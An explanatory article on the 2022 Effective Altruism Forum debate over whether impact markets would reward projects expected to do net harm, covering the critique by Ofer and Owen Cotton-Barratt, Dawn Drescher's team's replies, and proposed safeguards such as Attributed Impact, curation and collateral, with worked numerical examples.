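# "Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects": the 2022 critique and the Impact Markets team's reply

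## What is an impact market, and who was building one in 2022?

In an impact market, investors fund charitable projects early and hope to sell their share of the credit to a funder later. On 21 June 2022, the forum user Ofer and the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt published *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* on the Effective Altruism Forum, the main discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. They argued that such a market would pay people to gamble on projects likely to do harm. Dawn Drescher, replying for a small team that was already building such a market, agreed that the risks were real but did not think they were a reason to stop.

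Prizes are an old and familiar way to pay for good work after it is done. Drescher compared an impact market to a prize contest in which contestants may raise money beforehand by promising their backers a share of the prize, and credited two researchers, Katja Grace and Paul Christiano, with the initial inspiration. On the same forum, Linda Linsefors (2020) had recommended buying finished work as a complement to grants in *The Case for Impact Purchase*. In an impact market, investors also fund the work while it is under way, which buying finished work does not do by itself.

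### One paper, start to finish

For example, a researcher might need $2,000 (the numbers here are invented) to write a paper on how long cheap water filters last. The researcher first writes an impact certificate, a contract recording who owns what share of the credit for a defined project. It states what the paper will cover, who will write it and by when. An investor who knows the researcher pays the $2,000 in exchange for 80% of the certificate, and the researcher keeps the other 20%.

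The project then often fails because, say, the researcher loses interest, the data turn out to be useless, or reviewers reject the paper. Nobody wants the certificate, and the investor loses $2,000. But suppose the paper is published and proves useful, and a retroactive funder (or retro funder) offers $20,000 for the whole certificate. A retro funder is typically a foundation that pays for a project's good results after they have appeared. The investor receives $16,000 and the researcher $4,000.

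Whether the investor's $2,000 was a sensible bet depends on the odds. Suppose the retro funder, knowing only what is in the proposals, would expect one in ten of this kind to succeed. At those odds, an 80% share is worth $1,600 on average, and the investor should have kept the money. But this investor has worked with the researcher before and puts the chance at one in five, which makes the share worth $3,200. The expected profit comes from knowing something the funder doesn't. The funder spends the same $20,000 it would have spent on ten $2,000 grants to get one success. However, it only has to read one finished paper instead of ten proposals.

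The investor can also sell early, to a second investor who thinks the paper's prospects have improved. The second investor's bid, like every later bid, depends on a guess about what a retro funder will eventually pay. A retro funder who acquires the certificate may hold it, resell it or permanently retire it, which Drescher called consuming it.

Much of the early thinking went into the certificate, because credit for the same work is easy to sell twice. In Drescher's example, someone sells the impact of "A fundraiser for Rethink Priorities" and later sells the impact of "A fundraiser at a vertical farming expo", when both were the same event. Drescher and Cotton-Barratt drafted rules against this, under which a certificate should be as clear and concrete as possible and everyone with a legal right in the work should issue it together. A paper with named authors meets these rules easily, but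 a promise to "do something for animal rights" does not, partly because a buyer cannot tell what the issuer will do and the wording leaves room for something harmful.

If the paper in the water filter example fails, the investor loses $2,000 and no one else loses anything. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt were worried about projects whose failure does damage that no certificate holder has to pay for.

### Why supporters wanted one

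The main benefit claimed was less work for funders. Drescher wrote that a funder who hopes for 10% of its grantees to succeed cuts its work tenfold by looking only at the successes. This is the team's own estimate, based on an assumed success rate rather than data from a working market. The saving was in assessment work, not money, since Drescher expected funders to pay correspondingly higher rewards for the projects they did buy.

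In the team's main paper, *Toward Impact Markets* (March 2022), Drescher gave the example of a conference a year away. The organisers might fall out, book too late to get a venue, or run into a pandemic. Once the conference is over, these uncertainties are gone, and the funder only has to judge whether it did any good. If vetting a team takes a day and one proposal in five succeeds, the funder saves five days for every successful conference. It can pay five times the ordinary grant for that conference and still be better off.

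Drescher's larger figures are harder to believe. The paper estimates the possible gain for funders who back long shots at one or two orders of magnitude, and links to another estimate of 60 to 11,000 times the efficiency of ordinary grants. That range is so wide mostly because nobody knew much about the inputs.

The second benefit was reach. Grantmakers are limited by where they live and whom they know, and building trust with a stranger abroad takes a lot of effort. Investors are spread across countries and professions, and some already know the founder. Drescher thought the pool of such investors could be orders of magnitude larger than the pool of grant evaluators, and that they could back projects too small for a generalist funder to bother assessing.

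At least one person wanted to take the investor's role. In early 2022 a cryptocurrency investor explained in *being an individual alignment grantmaker* how to give money to people working on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. This donor had given roughly $40,000 over the previous twelve months and pledged about $200,000 more for the following two years, mostly in one-year grants of $14,000 to $20,000 to people the large funds might never hear from. The donor planned to sell the impact of the successful grants once a market existed and spend the proceeds on more grants. Supporters of impact markets had this kind of arrangement in mind, in which a person with time and local knowledge funds a project before a bigger funder pays for its impact.

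A third attraction concerned donors who change their minds. The pseudonymous post *impact certificates on a blockchain*, which came before the March paper, starts from its author's guess that their own giving had become about 100 times more effective between 2012 and 2015. The money donated in the earlier years was gone, whereas someone who had bought shares in a company could have sold them and put the money elsewhere.

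These benefits do not extend to all charitable projects. When eight or nine projects in ten succeed anyway, a retro funder has little reason to pay a large premium for success, and an outside investor is unlikely to know much that the funder doesn't. Drescher illustrated the mechanics with a distribution of malaria nets, but added that such safe investments were probably unsuitable for the market. The market was better suited to individuals and young charities that had no track record and were attempting things that usually fail. The effects of such projects are also the hardest to judge in advance, which is important to the objection.

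### The team and its contest

In June 2022, the Impact Markets team was Drescher, Dony Christie and Matt Brooks. Kenny Bambridge had also worked with them at the time of the March paper. Drescher said the three had almost 20 years of combined experience in effective altruism and had chosen impact markets after comparing them with other things they could do. They did not expect to get rich from the work.

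The project had some roots in cryptocurrency. *impact certificates on a blockchain* proposed trading certificates as digital tokens on a decentralised exchange, and asked readers whether demand would justify the legal and technical costs. An earlier attempt had used a Google Doc for the terms and a spreadsheet for the owners. The team's first prototype was an auction on a test version of the Ethereum blockchain. By June 2022 the team had switched to an ordinary web application, and Drescher pointed out that they could unplug its server at any time.

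*Toward Impact Markets* set out the whole design: retro funders, certificates, an auction platform and, much later, something like shares in entire charities. It also listed many ways the design could go wrong, and Drescher asked readers to add to the list. The team wanted $100,000 to spend more time on the project, and between about $10,000 and $1 million for experiments in retroactive funding. Backers could pledge the experiment money without handing it over in advance.

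The first public experiment was a contest for posts on the Effective Altruism Forum. The team and any funders who joined would spend about $10,000 buying the impact of posts written in May and June 2022. The team put the chance of spending the full sum at 90% or more. Authors had until 30 June to submit, and the team would decide in July which posts to bid for. It wanted deals above roughly $250, such as half the impact of a post valued at $500. Authors could turn down an offer or ask for a different price, and could share the credit with co-authors or editors. The certificate had to cover the post alone, so that someone writing about a charity they had founded could not sell the charity's impact along with the article. The team also invited posts arguing that other entrants had cheated.

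The team was also receiving an investment recommended through the regranting programme of the Future Fund, a grantmaker funded by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The programme let outside individuals recommend where some of the fund's money should go.

The contest's organisers told authors not to take money from investors in advance, because doing so might break securities law. Without investors, the contest lacked most of what separates an impact market from a prize. It could test whether people would submit certificates and whether buyers and authors could agree on a price, but not whether investors pick good projects or whether the hope of profit draws them towards dangerous ones.

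### The objection before June 2022

The team had known about the problem for some time. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt say in a footnote that Ryan Carey, another Forum contributor, was probably the first to point it out. It came up again in the comments on *impact certificates on a blockchain*, where one reader noted that a certificate's price can't fall below zero, however much harm the project does. The post's author, who had been thinking about ways to bet against bad charities, took a while to see that this was a different problem, but had already called the "disconnect between distributions" very important and dangerous.

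By early 2022, the team's unpublished draft had named the problem "distribution mismatch", the gap between investors' losses, which are limited to their stake, and a project's harm, which is not. In the discussion under *being an individual alignment grantmaker*, the commenter MakoYass, who generally favoured certificate markets, expected the existing designs to make the alignment problem worse on balance. Drescher recognised this worry as distribution mismatch, and wrote that Ofer had pointed it out and that it had been the main difficulty of the past months. Drescher offered five partial remedies, but was not confident that they would be enough, and described three ways forward: build the markets, build only a safe and tightly controlled part of them, or give up building and help other groups do it more safely. Drescher's position at the time was between the first two.

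These early 2022 comments confirm that Drescher was thinking about the problem before the critics published. Drescher later said that the team had spent June 2021 to March 2022 thinking almost exclusively about downsides. A self-critical dialogue by Drescher, *Intellectual Turing Test Red-Teaming Impact Markets*, dates the first proposal to screen projects to August 2021. Both later claims are recollections from someone defending a record.

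The March paper listed distribution mismatch first among the risks. Drescher was most worried about charities that could do either extreme good or extreme harm, since a profit-seeking investor would share in the benefits but not bear any of the harm. The paper's main answer was Attributed Impact, a rule that values a project at the lower of its expected value before it begins (ex ante) and its value after results are known (ex post).

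The issue came up again when the team announced the contest and said it would pay for outcomes rather than promises. A commenter objected that readers would think retro funders simply buy whatever turned out well. The team replied that it had cut a section on downsides to keep the announcement short, and that no post could be worth more than its expected value before it was written. The commenter was not satisfied, arguing that short, simple instructions are the ones people remember.

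Ofer and Cotton-Barratt were both familiar with the subject before their critique appeared on 21 June. Ofer's Forum profile describes an interest in reducing the downside risks of effective altruist work, including those that come from conflicts of interest in funding. Cotton-Barratt had helped with the design, including the certificate rules, and had presented the idea with Drescher at Funding the Commons, a conference on paying for public goods. The March paper credits both men with contributing to its ideas and promises each of them 1% of its impact. In their critique, they still favoured experiments in dividing credit among a project's contributors, but objected to markets that encourage funders to pay afterwards.

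## How could a market reward a project that everyone expects to do harm?

A certificate's price can't fall below zero. Nobody wants the certificate of a project that achieves nothing or does enormous damage, so in either case the investors lose only their stake. The argument of *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* rests on investors losing the same amount in both cases, even though the outcomes are very different for the world.

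Suppose a project costs $50,000 and everyone agrees about its prospects (the numbers are again invented):

| Outcome | Chance | Value to the world | What a retro funder pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 10% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| No effect | 60% | $0 | $0 |
| Harm | 30% | −$2,000,000 | $0 |
| Average | | −$500,000 | $100,000 |

On average, the project does $500,000 of harm, so a donor who cared about results would refuse to fund it. Its certificate is still worth $100,000, because it has a one-in-ten chance of selling for $1 million. An investor who covers the project's $50,000 cost can expect a $50,000 profit.

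More generally, if p is the probability of an outcome and V is its value to the world in dollars, then

true value = sum of p × V

price ≈ sum of p × max(V, 0)

where max(V, 0) means V if V is positive and zero otherwise. The price is too high by exactly the expected harm, which here is 30% of $2 million, or $600,000. For a project that can't hurt anyone, such as the paper on water filters, the two sums are equal and the market works as its supporters intended.

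The size of the harm doesn't affect the price. If the bad outcome did $2 billion of harm instead of $2 million, the certificate would still be worth $100,000. A harmless project that cost the same $50,000 and was certain to do $90,000 of good would earn its investor only $40,000, so someone who cared only about money would pick the harmful one.

All this assumes a naive impact market with no safeguards, where retro funders look only at results and pay full value for them. If they paid half, the investor in the example would just break even. But they would then also pay half for good projects, and would lose investors in those too.

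In *Impact Markets* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander described a similar case while considering whether to run a grants programme this way. A $1 million project to cure malaria in Senegal would be worth $5 million if it worked, but would have a 25% chance of causing side effects that cost $100 million. Alexander puts the average result at a loss of $20 million, yet an investor could still expect to receive $3.75 million on the $1 million spent. The project would probably succeed, so the problem isn't limited to projects that are unlikely to work.

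### Nobody has to be wrong or malicious

An investor can gain by funding a project that everyone agrees is a bad idea, as in the example above. In the discussion under the critique, a member of the Impact Markets team suggested a contest entry on the future of nuclear war as a possible case of the problem, since its speculations might give ideas to people who want to do harm. On this reading, the problem arises because some people think a project is good, others think it is bad, and only the first group bids. Ofer replied that the mismatch would exist even if everyone in the world had the same information and beliefs.

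Excluding people who intend harm doesn't help either. In its reply, the team compared giving up on impact markets because of their risks to giving up on self-driving cars because an attacker can alter a street sign. Ofer thought a closer comparison was a car that itself took dangerous risks to arrive sooner.

### The most generous buyer sets the price

Disagreement among real funders makes the problem worse. An investor needs only one retro funder to like a project, as long as that funder has the money and arrives in time. The price therefore follows the most that any future retro funder might pay, and careful funders do little to lower it by declining to buy.

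Ofer's example was OpenAI. Many people in effective altruism seemed to think it was net-negative, and Ofer asked readers to imagine that all of them did, without asserting that they were right. A commenter suggested that someone could post an early warning asking retro funders not to reward OpenAI even if it turned out well. Ofer answered that the certificates could still be worth $100 million if investors saw a 10% chance that some later funder would pay $1 billion plus interest. Ofer also doubted that the warnings would appear, because people rarely criticise each other's work in public, and announcing that a colleague's experiment is dangerous can draw attention to it.

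In an earlier comment on *being an individual alignment grantmaker*, Ofer gave a rule of thumb that the price falls to a tenth of what a naive market would pay only if investors see less than about a 10% chance that at least one relevant funder will approve of the project. This condition is hard to meet when there are many funders. If 100 funders each had an independent 1% chance of misjudging the project, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of them would.

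This resembles the unilateralist's curse, in which many people can each act alone and the one who most overrates an action takes it. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt accept that ordinary grants have the same weakness, since a project needs only one funder. They think a market makes it much worse by adding luck in how projects turn out to the differences of opinion among funders.

It is unclear how often the curse does damage in practice. One commenter asked for a real case and thought that this kind of reasoning had mostly stifled new ideas. Ofer offered a conditional example. If COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory during research meant to prevent pandemics, perhaps many people had considered such experiments and almost all had decided against them. The commenter did not accept that the people in that story were carefully trying to do good, and the two did not resolve their disagreement. The example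 is weak evidence in any case, because it depends on a disputed theory about the pandemic's origin.

Drescher's more practical objection was that few investors would bet serious money on a buyer who might never appear. In the earlier discussion, Drescher compared these investors to people who register thousands of domain names hoping to resell a few. They only buy very cheap names, and nobody can do much harm with $50 or $100. An investor with a larger sum might have to wait five or twenty years, and Drescher thought they could earn 10–30% a year elsewhere without risk. That figure was very optimistic, but even at 10%, a stake held for twenty years would have to grow almost sevenfold to match the alternative.

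Ofer answered that the unexpected buyer could be a well-meaning retro funder rather than a stranger with odd values. Out of 100 such funders, some might honestly judge that an AI company such as OpenAI or Anthropic had been a good bet from the start. Drescher replied that if honest mistakes were the only worry, impact markets would change little, because altruistic funders already gave such organisations a lot of money directly. Both agreed that much depends on whether retro funders can fairly judge a project's original prospects once they know it succeeded.

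Drescher's objection is convincing for a small market with one known buyer, like the 2022 contest, but much weaker for the market the team hoped to build. Ofer asked the team to imagine retro funders spending billions of dollars five years later, when buying up risky certificates would look like an ordinary investment strategy.

### Projects that no ordinary funder chose

A market changes which projects get money even without a reckless buyer. Ofer proposed a thought experiment in which effective altruist funders pledge $10 million to buy certificates in five years, in a market with no safeguards and no other final buyers. Some projects go ahead because investors hope for a share of the $10 million. Others miss out on grants because that money is no longer available.

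The funders would have judged the lost projects worthwhile in advance. The new ones got funding because they had some chance of looking very good afterwards. Ofer tentatively concluded that the new projects would do harm on average, because no effective altruist funder had chosen to support them. This is worse than the ordinary unilateralist's curse, in which at least one person believes in the project, because here a project can go ahead without anyone believing in it.

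The weak point is the assumption about why funders didn't choose these projects. They may have turned a project down, or they may never have heard of it. Funding overlooked projects was one of the main reasons for wanting a market. Ofer accepted that an efficient market would probably fund some excellent projects that grantmakers could not find or assess, but replied that it would also fund harmful ones because it can't reliably separate the two. Neither side had data on how many of each it would fund.

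One commenter pressed Ofer on this, saying that the critique read like a rule against doing harm rather than a comparison of costs and benefits. Ofer replied with a test that estimates the expected value of a typical project in a field twice, the second time assuming that nothing goes badly wrong. If the second figure is much higher, he argued, people should be very sceptical of impact markets in that field. In the worked example, the first figure is −$500,000 and the second is about $143,000. For the water filter paper, the two figures are the same. The test shows where a market would be dangerous, but not whether the gains would outweigh the losses overall, and the commenter's question stayed open.

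### Why AI and other existential risks are the hard case

Paying for results works best when people can see the results, as they can after a conference. It is harder to see the results of attempts to reduce existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential. Ofer thought that usually "no one on Earth" could reliably evaluate such an attempt, and asked whether creating OpenAI or Anthropic had been good or bad on balance. If nobody can answer that years later, a retro funder loses most of the advantage of waiting, but investors still have a reason to gamble.

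Ofer also believed that most projects with a substantial chance of preventing an existential catastrophe have a substantial chance of causing one. If the two chances are about equal, a project's expected value is close to zero, but its certificate can still be worth a lot of money. Drescher had noticed before the critique appeared that when the bad outcome is extinction, investors lose their bet only in worlds where they couldn't have spent the winnings.

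According to Ofer and Cotton-Barratt, AI safety work can do harm by spreading dangerous ideas, running dangerous experiments, bringing forward the arrival of powerful AI or intensifying competition among AI labs. Outreach can also backfire by giving influential people a bad first impression of the subject. In a later discussion, one of the two added that safety research might reassure decision-makers who ought to stay worried. The people doing such work usually mean well, and the harm may come years later through someone else's actions.

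Participants disagreed about how common such projects are. One member of the team was sympathetic to the view that they are common, and had worried for some time that the movement to reduce existential risk might be increasing it. But this member thought a significant fraction of projects came close to being reliably good. Drescher found the view unusual, at least if it covered ordinary forum posts, and could seldom think of many ways a given post might do damage.

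The commenter MakoYass singled out AI for a separate reason. Impact markets pay for public goods, things that anyone can use once they exist. Progress in AI consists largely of knowledge and software, which are public goods, so MakoYass expected such markets to strongly reward work that speeds it up. The benefits would come before the harm. Drescher was somewhat reassured that much AI research already makes money in ordinary markets, so an impact market might add little.

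A commenter on the critique also argued that anyone who wants to advance AI can already found a startup and raise money. Ofer agreed, but said that without an impact market it may be impossible to profit from publishing a forum post with an important insight into building artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's). The commenter thought moderators could take down such a post. Ofer replied that it can be very hard to judge whether a post is harmful, and that deleting it might lead more people to read it.

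Ofer then asked the commenter to consider only posts that turn out to have an enormous effect, good or bad. Ofer said that almost all alignment researchers would see more than a 10% chance that such a post would be extremely harmful, and that a naive impact market would encourage its author to treat that outcome as neutral. The commenter replied, "You changed my mind!"

### Startups and limited liability

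Austin Chen, a co-founder of the prediction market site Manifold, asked why impact markets should face a stricter test than startups, whose investors also can't lose more than their stake. Laws on pollution and labour would apply to both, and Chen expected impact markets to produce better results than ordinary business because their final buyers would at least be trying to do good.

Ofer replied that impact markets would fund projects that business investors ignore. It may be impossible to get rich by running an aggressive campaign to recruit people into effective altruism, or by publishing a list of the most dangerous virology experiments to try to stop them, and either might do more harm than good. Ofer also thought there was a substantial chance that any existential catastrophe would come from people following their financial incentives, and did not want to strengthen those incentives.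 Chen answered that people will always follow such incentives and that an impact market was a way to point them in a better direction, but the two did not settle the disagreement.

Cotton-Barratt answered that startups get feedback, because their work usually grows if it goes well and stops if it goes badly, and people they injure can sue. Cotton-Barratt was most worried about single actions whose effects last even if nobody repeats them, such as publishing a dangerous idea, and was more open to markets for work that people can repeat and scale up. Cotton-Barratt also argued that many of the most important fields already attracted people who were earnestly trying to do good. An impact market could replace them with people earnestly trying to do "high-variance things", who might do a lot before anyone knew whether it had been valuable. Chen replied that impact markets should be seen as experiments,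 and wasn't sure they disagreed much. But Cotton-Barratt still thought that starting an impact market at that point was more likely to crowd out better-understood versions than to help them.

The commenter who had asked about costs and benefits raised limited liability, the rule that shareholders don't owe a company's debts. It also lets people profit from a venture's success without being liable for all the losses if it fails. Societies adopted it anyway, because people invest too little in new ventures when they risk everything they own. The commenter accepted that existential risk might be an exception, but didn't think this was obvious. However, limited liability protects the shareholders, and the company itself can still lose everything it owns in court, whereas a certificate holder's project may own nothing worth suing for. Alexander had a simpler answer to the comparison with business.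 He said that plenty of businesses make the world worse, and that charities should hold themselves to a higher standard because they exist to make it better.

Much of this disagreement depends on where the money would otherwise go. If impact markets drew investors away from harmful companies, as one commenter hoped, Chen's comparison would be the right one. But Ofer's $10 million would otherwise have gone to grants that a funder had already judged to be good, so being better than the average startup is not enough.

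### Prizes and offers on Twitter

The team preferred to compare impact markets with prizes. Drescher pointed out that prize contests have long rewarded results that may differ from what people should have expected beforehand, and that such contests "don't routinely seem to cause catastrophes". The team conceded that prizes have the same flaw, since a contestant who believes the judges would reward a reckless project has a reason to start one.

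The record of prizes offers some reassurance, but not much, because a catastrophe that happened once in a thousand contests would not look like a regular result of them. Most prizes also reward work in fields where failure is harmless, and many pay out within months. In Drescher's self-critical dialogue, an imagined Ofer argues that judges who decide after a month still know little more than they did at the start. (The real Ofer did not endorse the text.) Drescher expected an impact market to eventually run in cycles of a year or two, with successful investors earning up to ten times their stake.

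The team also argued that anyone with money and a large Twitter following could already offer a reward for anything, including instructions for growing viruses, and could outbid careful funders. Ofer did not see how the harm other people could do made launching a market a better idea. Drescher compared the market to a new bazaar where thieves might sell stolen goods. Without any security, the bazaar would make their trade slightly easier, but enough security would make it less convenient for them than the places they already use, so it would no longer add to theft.

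Ofer rejected the analogy. Thieves already have other places to sell, he argued, but there seemed to be no large-scale retroactive funding for work on existential risk, and people who used the team's market would probably not have gone to Twitter without it. He also saw no clear line between thieves and honest traders, because the mismatch gives the same incentive to everyone who hopes to profit. He added that a successful market might inspire competitors with fewer rules. The team and Ofer did not agree on this, but his first point is hard to rebut. Twitter has no established way to find investors, divide the credit and resell it, and the team was building a marketplace because it expected these features to attract people and money that prizes did not.

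## Could safeguards remove the incentive?

The team's main safeguard was Attributed Impact, which values a project at the lower of its ex ante and ex post value. Under this rule, a gamble that was a bad idea beforehand earns nothing even if it succeeds. Drescher compared such a gamble to a doctor giving someone with a slight headache a drug that kills 99 people in 100. Even if the patient survives and loses the headache, the doctor was wrong to give the drug.

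The $50,000 project from the last section does $500,000 of harm on average, so its ex ante value is −$500,000 even if it succeeds and its ex post value is $1 million. A retro funder who follows the rule pays nothing, because the lower of the two values is negative. Investors lose their $50,000 whether or not the project succeeds, so they have no reason to fund it.

Using the rule literally as a price would also keep good projects from being funded. A funder who gives the water filter paper a one-in-ten chance of success puts its ex ante value at $2,000 and its ex post value, if it succeeds, at $20,000. If the funder paid only $2,000, investors would get that amount when the paper succeeded and nothing when it failed, so they would lose money on average. The team's March paper leaves prices to auctions and prize pools instead. In one of its examples, a funder raises a prize from $1,000 to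 $10,000 to $100,000 until good submissions arrive. Attributed Impact therefore makes more sense as a test a project must pass before anyone pays for its success.

How well the test works depends on who applies it. Let q be the probability, in investors' eyes, that after a success at least one retro funder wrongly decides the project was a good idea all along and pays the full $1 million. Then

price ≈ q × 10% × $1,000,000 = q × $100,000

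Investors will still fund the $50,000 project if q is more than one half. If q is 63%, as worked out earlier for 100 funders, the expected profit is about $13,000. If the same gamble cost $10,000, a q of just over 10% would be enough. Most of the argument about Attributed Impact was about how big q would be.

### Can a funder recognise a bad gamble that paid off?

Ofer and Cotton-Barratt expected hindsight bias to make such mistakes common, because a funder looking back at a project that worked can easily overestimate how good its prospects were. Investors can anticipate this, so they will pay more for the certificate before anyone knows how the project will turn out.

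The March paper describes Phil Trammell's suggestion that people preregister a project by issuing its certificate before starting work, and open a prediction market where people bet on the project's Attributed Impact. A retro funder could later look up the odds from before the work began. Preregistration would also stop people from running many risky projects and submitting only the successes, or from taking credit for luck. In the paper's example, an inventor secretly builds many useless machines, waits for a hurricane to change course, and claims that the nearest machine diverted it.

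However, someone has to settle the bets. If the retro funder's eventual verdict settles them, people who expect hindsight bias in that verdict will bet accordingly, and the early odds will contain the same bias.

In July 2022, Scott Alexander's *Impact Markets* suggested two ways to deal with gambles like the malaria project in Senegal. Retro funders could consider the possible harm when deciding what to buy, or the market could refuse to list projects that were especially likely to do great harm. Alexander admitted that both weaken the case for the market, since the point was that funders wouldn't have to be good at predicting the results of plans. But spotting possible bad effects sounded somewhat easier to him than working out whether a plan would succeed. He presented the first remedy as Ofer and Cotton-Barratt's conclusion, but they had described it as the team's approach and said it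 wasn't reliable enough.

In the Forum discussion of the article, the commenter A_donor argued that it isn't hard to see when a project has risked doing great harm. A_donor said that retro funders know more than ordinary funders, and that if someone warned them about hindsight bias, the major ones would correct for it well enough to avoid the really risky projects. Ofer strongly disagreed, adding the think tank CSET and high-security virology laboratories to OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of bets that are extremely hard to judge even afterwards. Ofer also argued that some of the possible harms are very indirect, citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's point that preventing a moderate disaster could be bad on balance if the disaster would have led people to protect themselves against a worse one.

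A_donor then made the narrower claim that dangerous projects are easier to identify afterwards than beforehand. Ofer agreed that a bad result is evidence that a project was risky, but said this doesn't help because the incentive comes from projects that end well. In the worked example, investors ask a funder to pay only in the one case in ten where nothing went wrong. The funder has more information by then, but it makes the project look safer than it was.

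### Funders with a simpler rule

Some retro funders might not try to follow Attributed Impact. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt thought many would prefer something like "you should buy impact that you like". Simple rules spread more easily, and a team that wants more people to use its market has a reason to promote them.

The full definition of Attributed Impact is complicated. It counts the interests of every being that matters morally, including animals and future people. It also compares a project with what an outsider would ordinarily have expected to happen, so that someone who regularly attacks computer networks can't sell credit for skipping an attack. It names a preferred theory of bargaining as well. Drescher replied that the main idea, judging actions by their expected results, was obvious to most effective altruists, and that sophisticated funders would need little explanation. Issuers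 would also have to argue in each certificate that their project met the definition, and Drescher hoped this would gradually make the definition customary.

This could work among a few funders who know each other, but Ofer worried about who would join later. He asked whether people could sell certificates for recruiting new retro funders, because the market would then reward them for bringing in careless ones. Drescher thought outreach was a bad fit for certificates because nobody can credibly own the credit for changing other people's behaviour.

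Drescher also wanted retro funders to watch the market and object when investors put a lot of money into projects the funders disliked. Some funders could buy only one kind of thing, such as scientific papers, to make their tastes easier to predict. These steps would lower q as long as the funders stayed the same, but they can't bind a funder who arrives five years later. For the same reason, Ofer warned that a short experiment with a few fixed buyers could go well without showing that an open market was safe. Drescher agreed that an experiment with the team as the only buyer would not reveal the risk.

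### When a failing project tries something dangerous

Attributed Impact looks at a project at two points in time, and Ofer noticed that a lot can happen in between. Suppose a harmless project is failing and its leaders own shares that will soon be worthless. They could try something dangerous in the hope of a spectacular success (invented numbers again):

| Month | What happens | Expected value at that point |
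|---|---|---|
| 0 | The project starts with a harmless plan | $200,000 |
| 6 | The plan is clearly failing | $0 |
| 7 | The leaders add a dangerous activity | −$500,000 |
| 12 | The activity happens to succeed | $1,000,000 |

The original rule compares month 0 with month 12, and the lower value is $200,000, so the project passes. Ofer suggested using the lowest expected value at any time from start to finish, which is −$500,000, so the project fails. Ofer thought this was only a partial fix, because some investors might overestimate the value of the dangerous activity throughout, and suggested that the market might need a way to cancel certificates after issuing them. The stricter rule would also penalize honest teams. If the leaders had rescued the project with a harmless idea in month 7, they would still earn nothing, because its value in month 6 would have been zero.

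Drescher preferred to define certificates narrowly. In Drescher's example, an activist issues a certificate for handing out 1,000 vegan leaflets at Barbican Station in London between April and August, but becomes disappointed with leafleting and blows up a slaughterhouse instead. A retro funder can reply that the certificate doesn't cover the explosion. To sell credit for it, the activist would need a new certificate, and investors would see the danger of killing people and going to prison.

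Ofer asked what would happen if the certificate was for creating an AI safety organisation that then did something risky nobody had planned. Drescher said a certificate for a whole organisation was much too vague, and that organisations should sell their activities one at a time, as a company sells its products. The team repeated this answer in June, and Ofer replied that the danger remained wherever people accepted vague certificates.

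Narrow certificates work well for leaflets and finished papers. They are less practical for research or new charities, where people often have good reasons to change their plans. New charities were also among the projects the market was supposed to help most.

### Curation and the pot

Drescher did not expect Attributed Impact to be enough by itself. More safeguards might reduce the risk from 50% to 1% and then to 0.1%, though never to zero, and Drescher wanted to combine as many as possible.

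The most direct safeguard was curation, in which people decide who and what can enter the market. A team of experts could read every certificate, admit only issuers they trusted, or let in investors and retro funders by invitation. The March paper suggests that newcomers might need a recommendation from an existing user and perhaps have to pass a quiz. It also suggests limiting a market to one subject, so that the curators need expertise in only one field. A market for AI safety research, for example, would exclude terrorist attacks. But Ofer thought good projects were hardest to tell from bad ones in AI safety.

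A member of the team suggested that rewarding more forum posts, except those with dangerous information, would be good. Ofer answered that this "essentially assumes the problem away". Deciding which posts to leave out is the difficult part. Curators at least decide before they know the result, so they avoid hindsight bias. But they have to do much of the assessment that the market was meant to save, and an outside funder can still reward a project they reject.

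The "pot" was meant to protect the market if careful retro funders ran out of money or were outnumbered. Investors would pay into a shared fund and link each payment to a certificate they owned. If a jury of experts later approved of the project, the pot would buy shares from them, dividing its budget in proportion to the value of each investor's holding multiplied by their payment. For example, if two investors each held $100,000 of a certificate and had paid in $10,000 and $30,000, the second would get three quarters of the budget. The pot would grow with the market, so the jury would keep roughly the same influence.

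Funding the pot is a problem. In the March paper's example, a $1 million distribution of malaria nets, the pot pays out about $1.86 million after receiving only about $174,000 from that project. The rest would have to come from donors or from many losing bets on other projects. The paper also raises the concern that clever investors would lure naive ones into the pot to enlarge it. Even a well-funded pot would be just one more buyer, so someone else could still pay $1 million for a lucky gamble if the pot didn't. Drescher admitted that the pot's influence was "not huge".

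### Making investors pay for harm

Another approach is to let people bet against bad projects, or to make the projects' backers bear some of the losses. Drescher had hoped that short selling would push down the prices of controversial certificates. A short seller borrows a certificate, sells it, and hopes to buy it back for less.

A commenter on the critique showed why this fails, using a certificate with a 10% chance of being worth $1 million. Suppose a short seller sells it today for $100,000. There is a 90% chance that buying it back will cost nothing and a 10% chance that it will cost $1 million. The average cost is $100,000, so the short seller only breaks even, and would lose money on average at any lower sale price. Short selling corrects a price that is too high compared with what retro funders will eventually pay. Here investors have predicted the payment correctly, and the price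 is too high only compared with the project's value to the world. Short sellers can still help if investors overestimate q, for instance by wrongly thinking they can fool the retro funders.

A commenter called harsimony proposed requiring collateral. Everyone who wanted a project considered for retroactive funding would deposit money, and a retro funder could destroy the deposit if the project turned out to be net-negative. The market would start with small deposits and raise them until bad projects were rare enough.

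The $50,000 project offers an average profit of $50,000 and has a 30% chance of doing harm. If its backers lose the deposit whenever harm occurs, they need to risk more than about $167,000 before the gamble stops being worthwhile. In general,

deposit needed = expected profit ÷ probability of harm

If the probability of harm were 1% and the expected profit stayed the same, the deposit would have to be $5 million. Collateral is therefore least practical for rare catastrophes, which were the critics' main concern. Large deposits would also keep out good projects with little money. The March paper had already conceded that no realistic deposit could cover the end of civilisation, although a deposit might discourage some investors. Another commenter noted that the scheme is easiest to run with a single retro funder known to everyone in advance.

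A_donor at first dismissed the critics' concerns but later decided there was "something here worth paying attention to" and suggested a related penalty. Retro funders could pay to mark a project as strongly net-negative, and its backers would lose some of their earnings from all their other projects. The idea depended on selling only to accredited investors, roughly people earning more than $200,000 a year, who couldn't easily open a new account for every gamble. A lawyer had told Alexander that a US market could probably operate legally with that restriction.

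Ofer replied that investors would still risk only the money they had in the market, while their possible gains were unlimited. He also doubted that funders would use the penalty, even if it cost them nothing, because people avoid directly costing other individuals money. A_donor thought that some funders would use it in the worst cases and that the threat would be enough. A_donor also defended limited liability, as the June commenter had, and thought Ofer was giving the risks too much weight.

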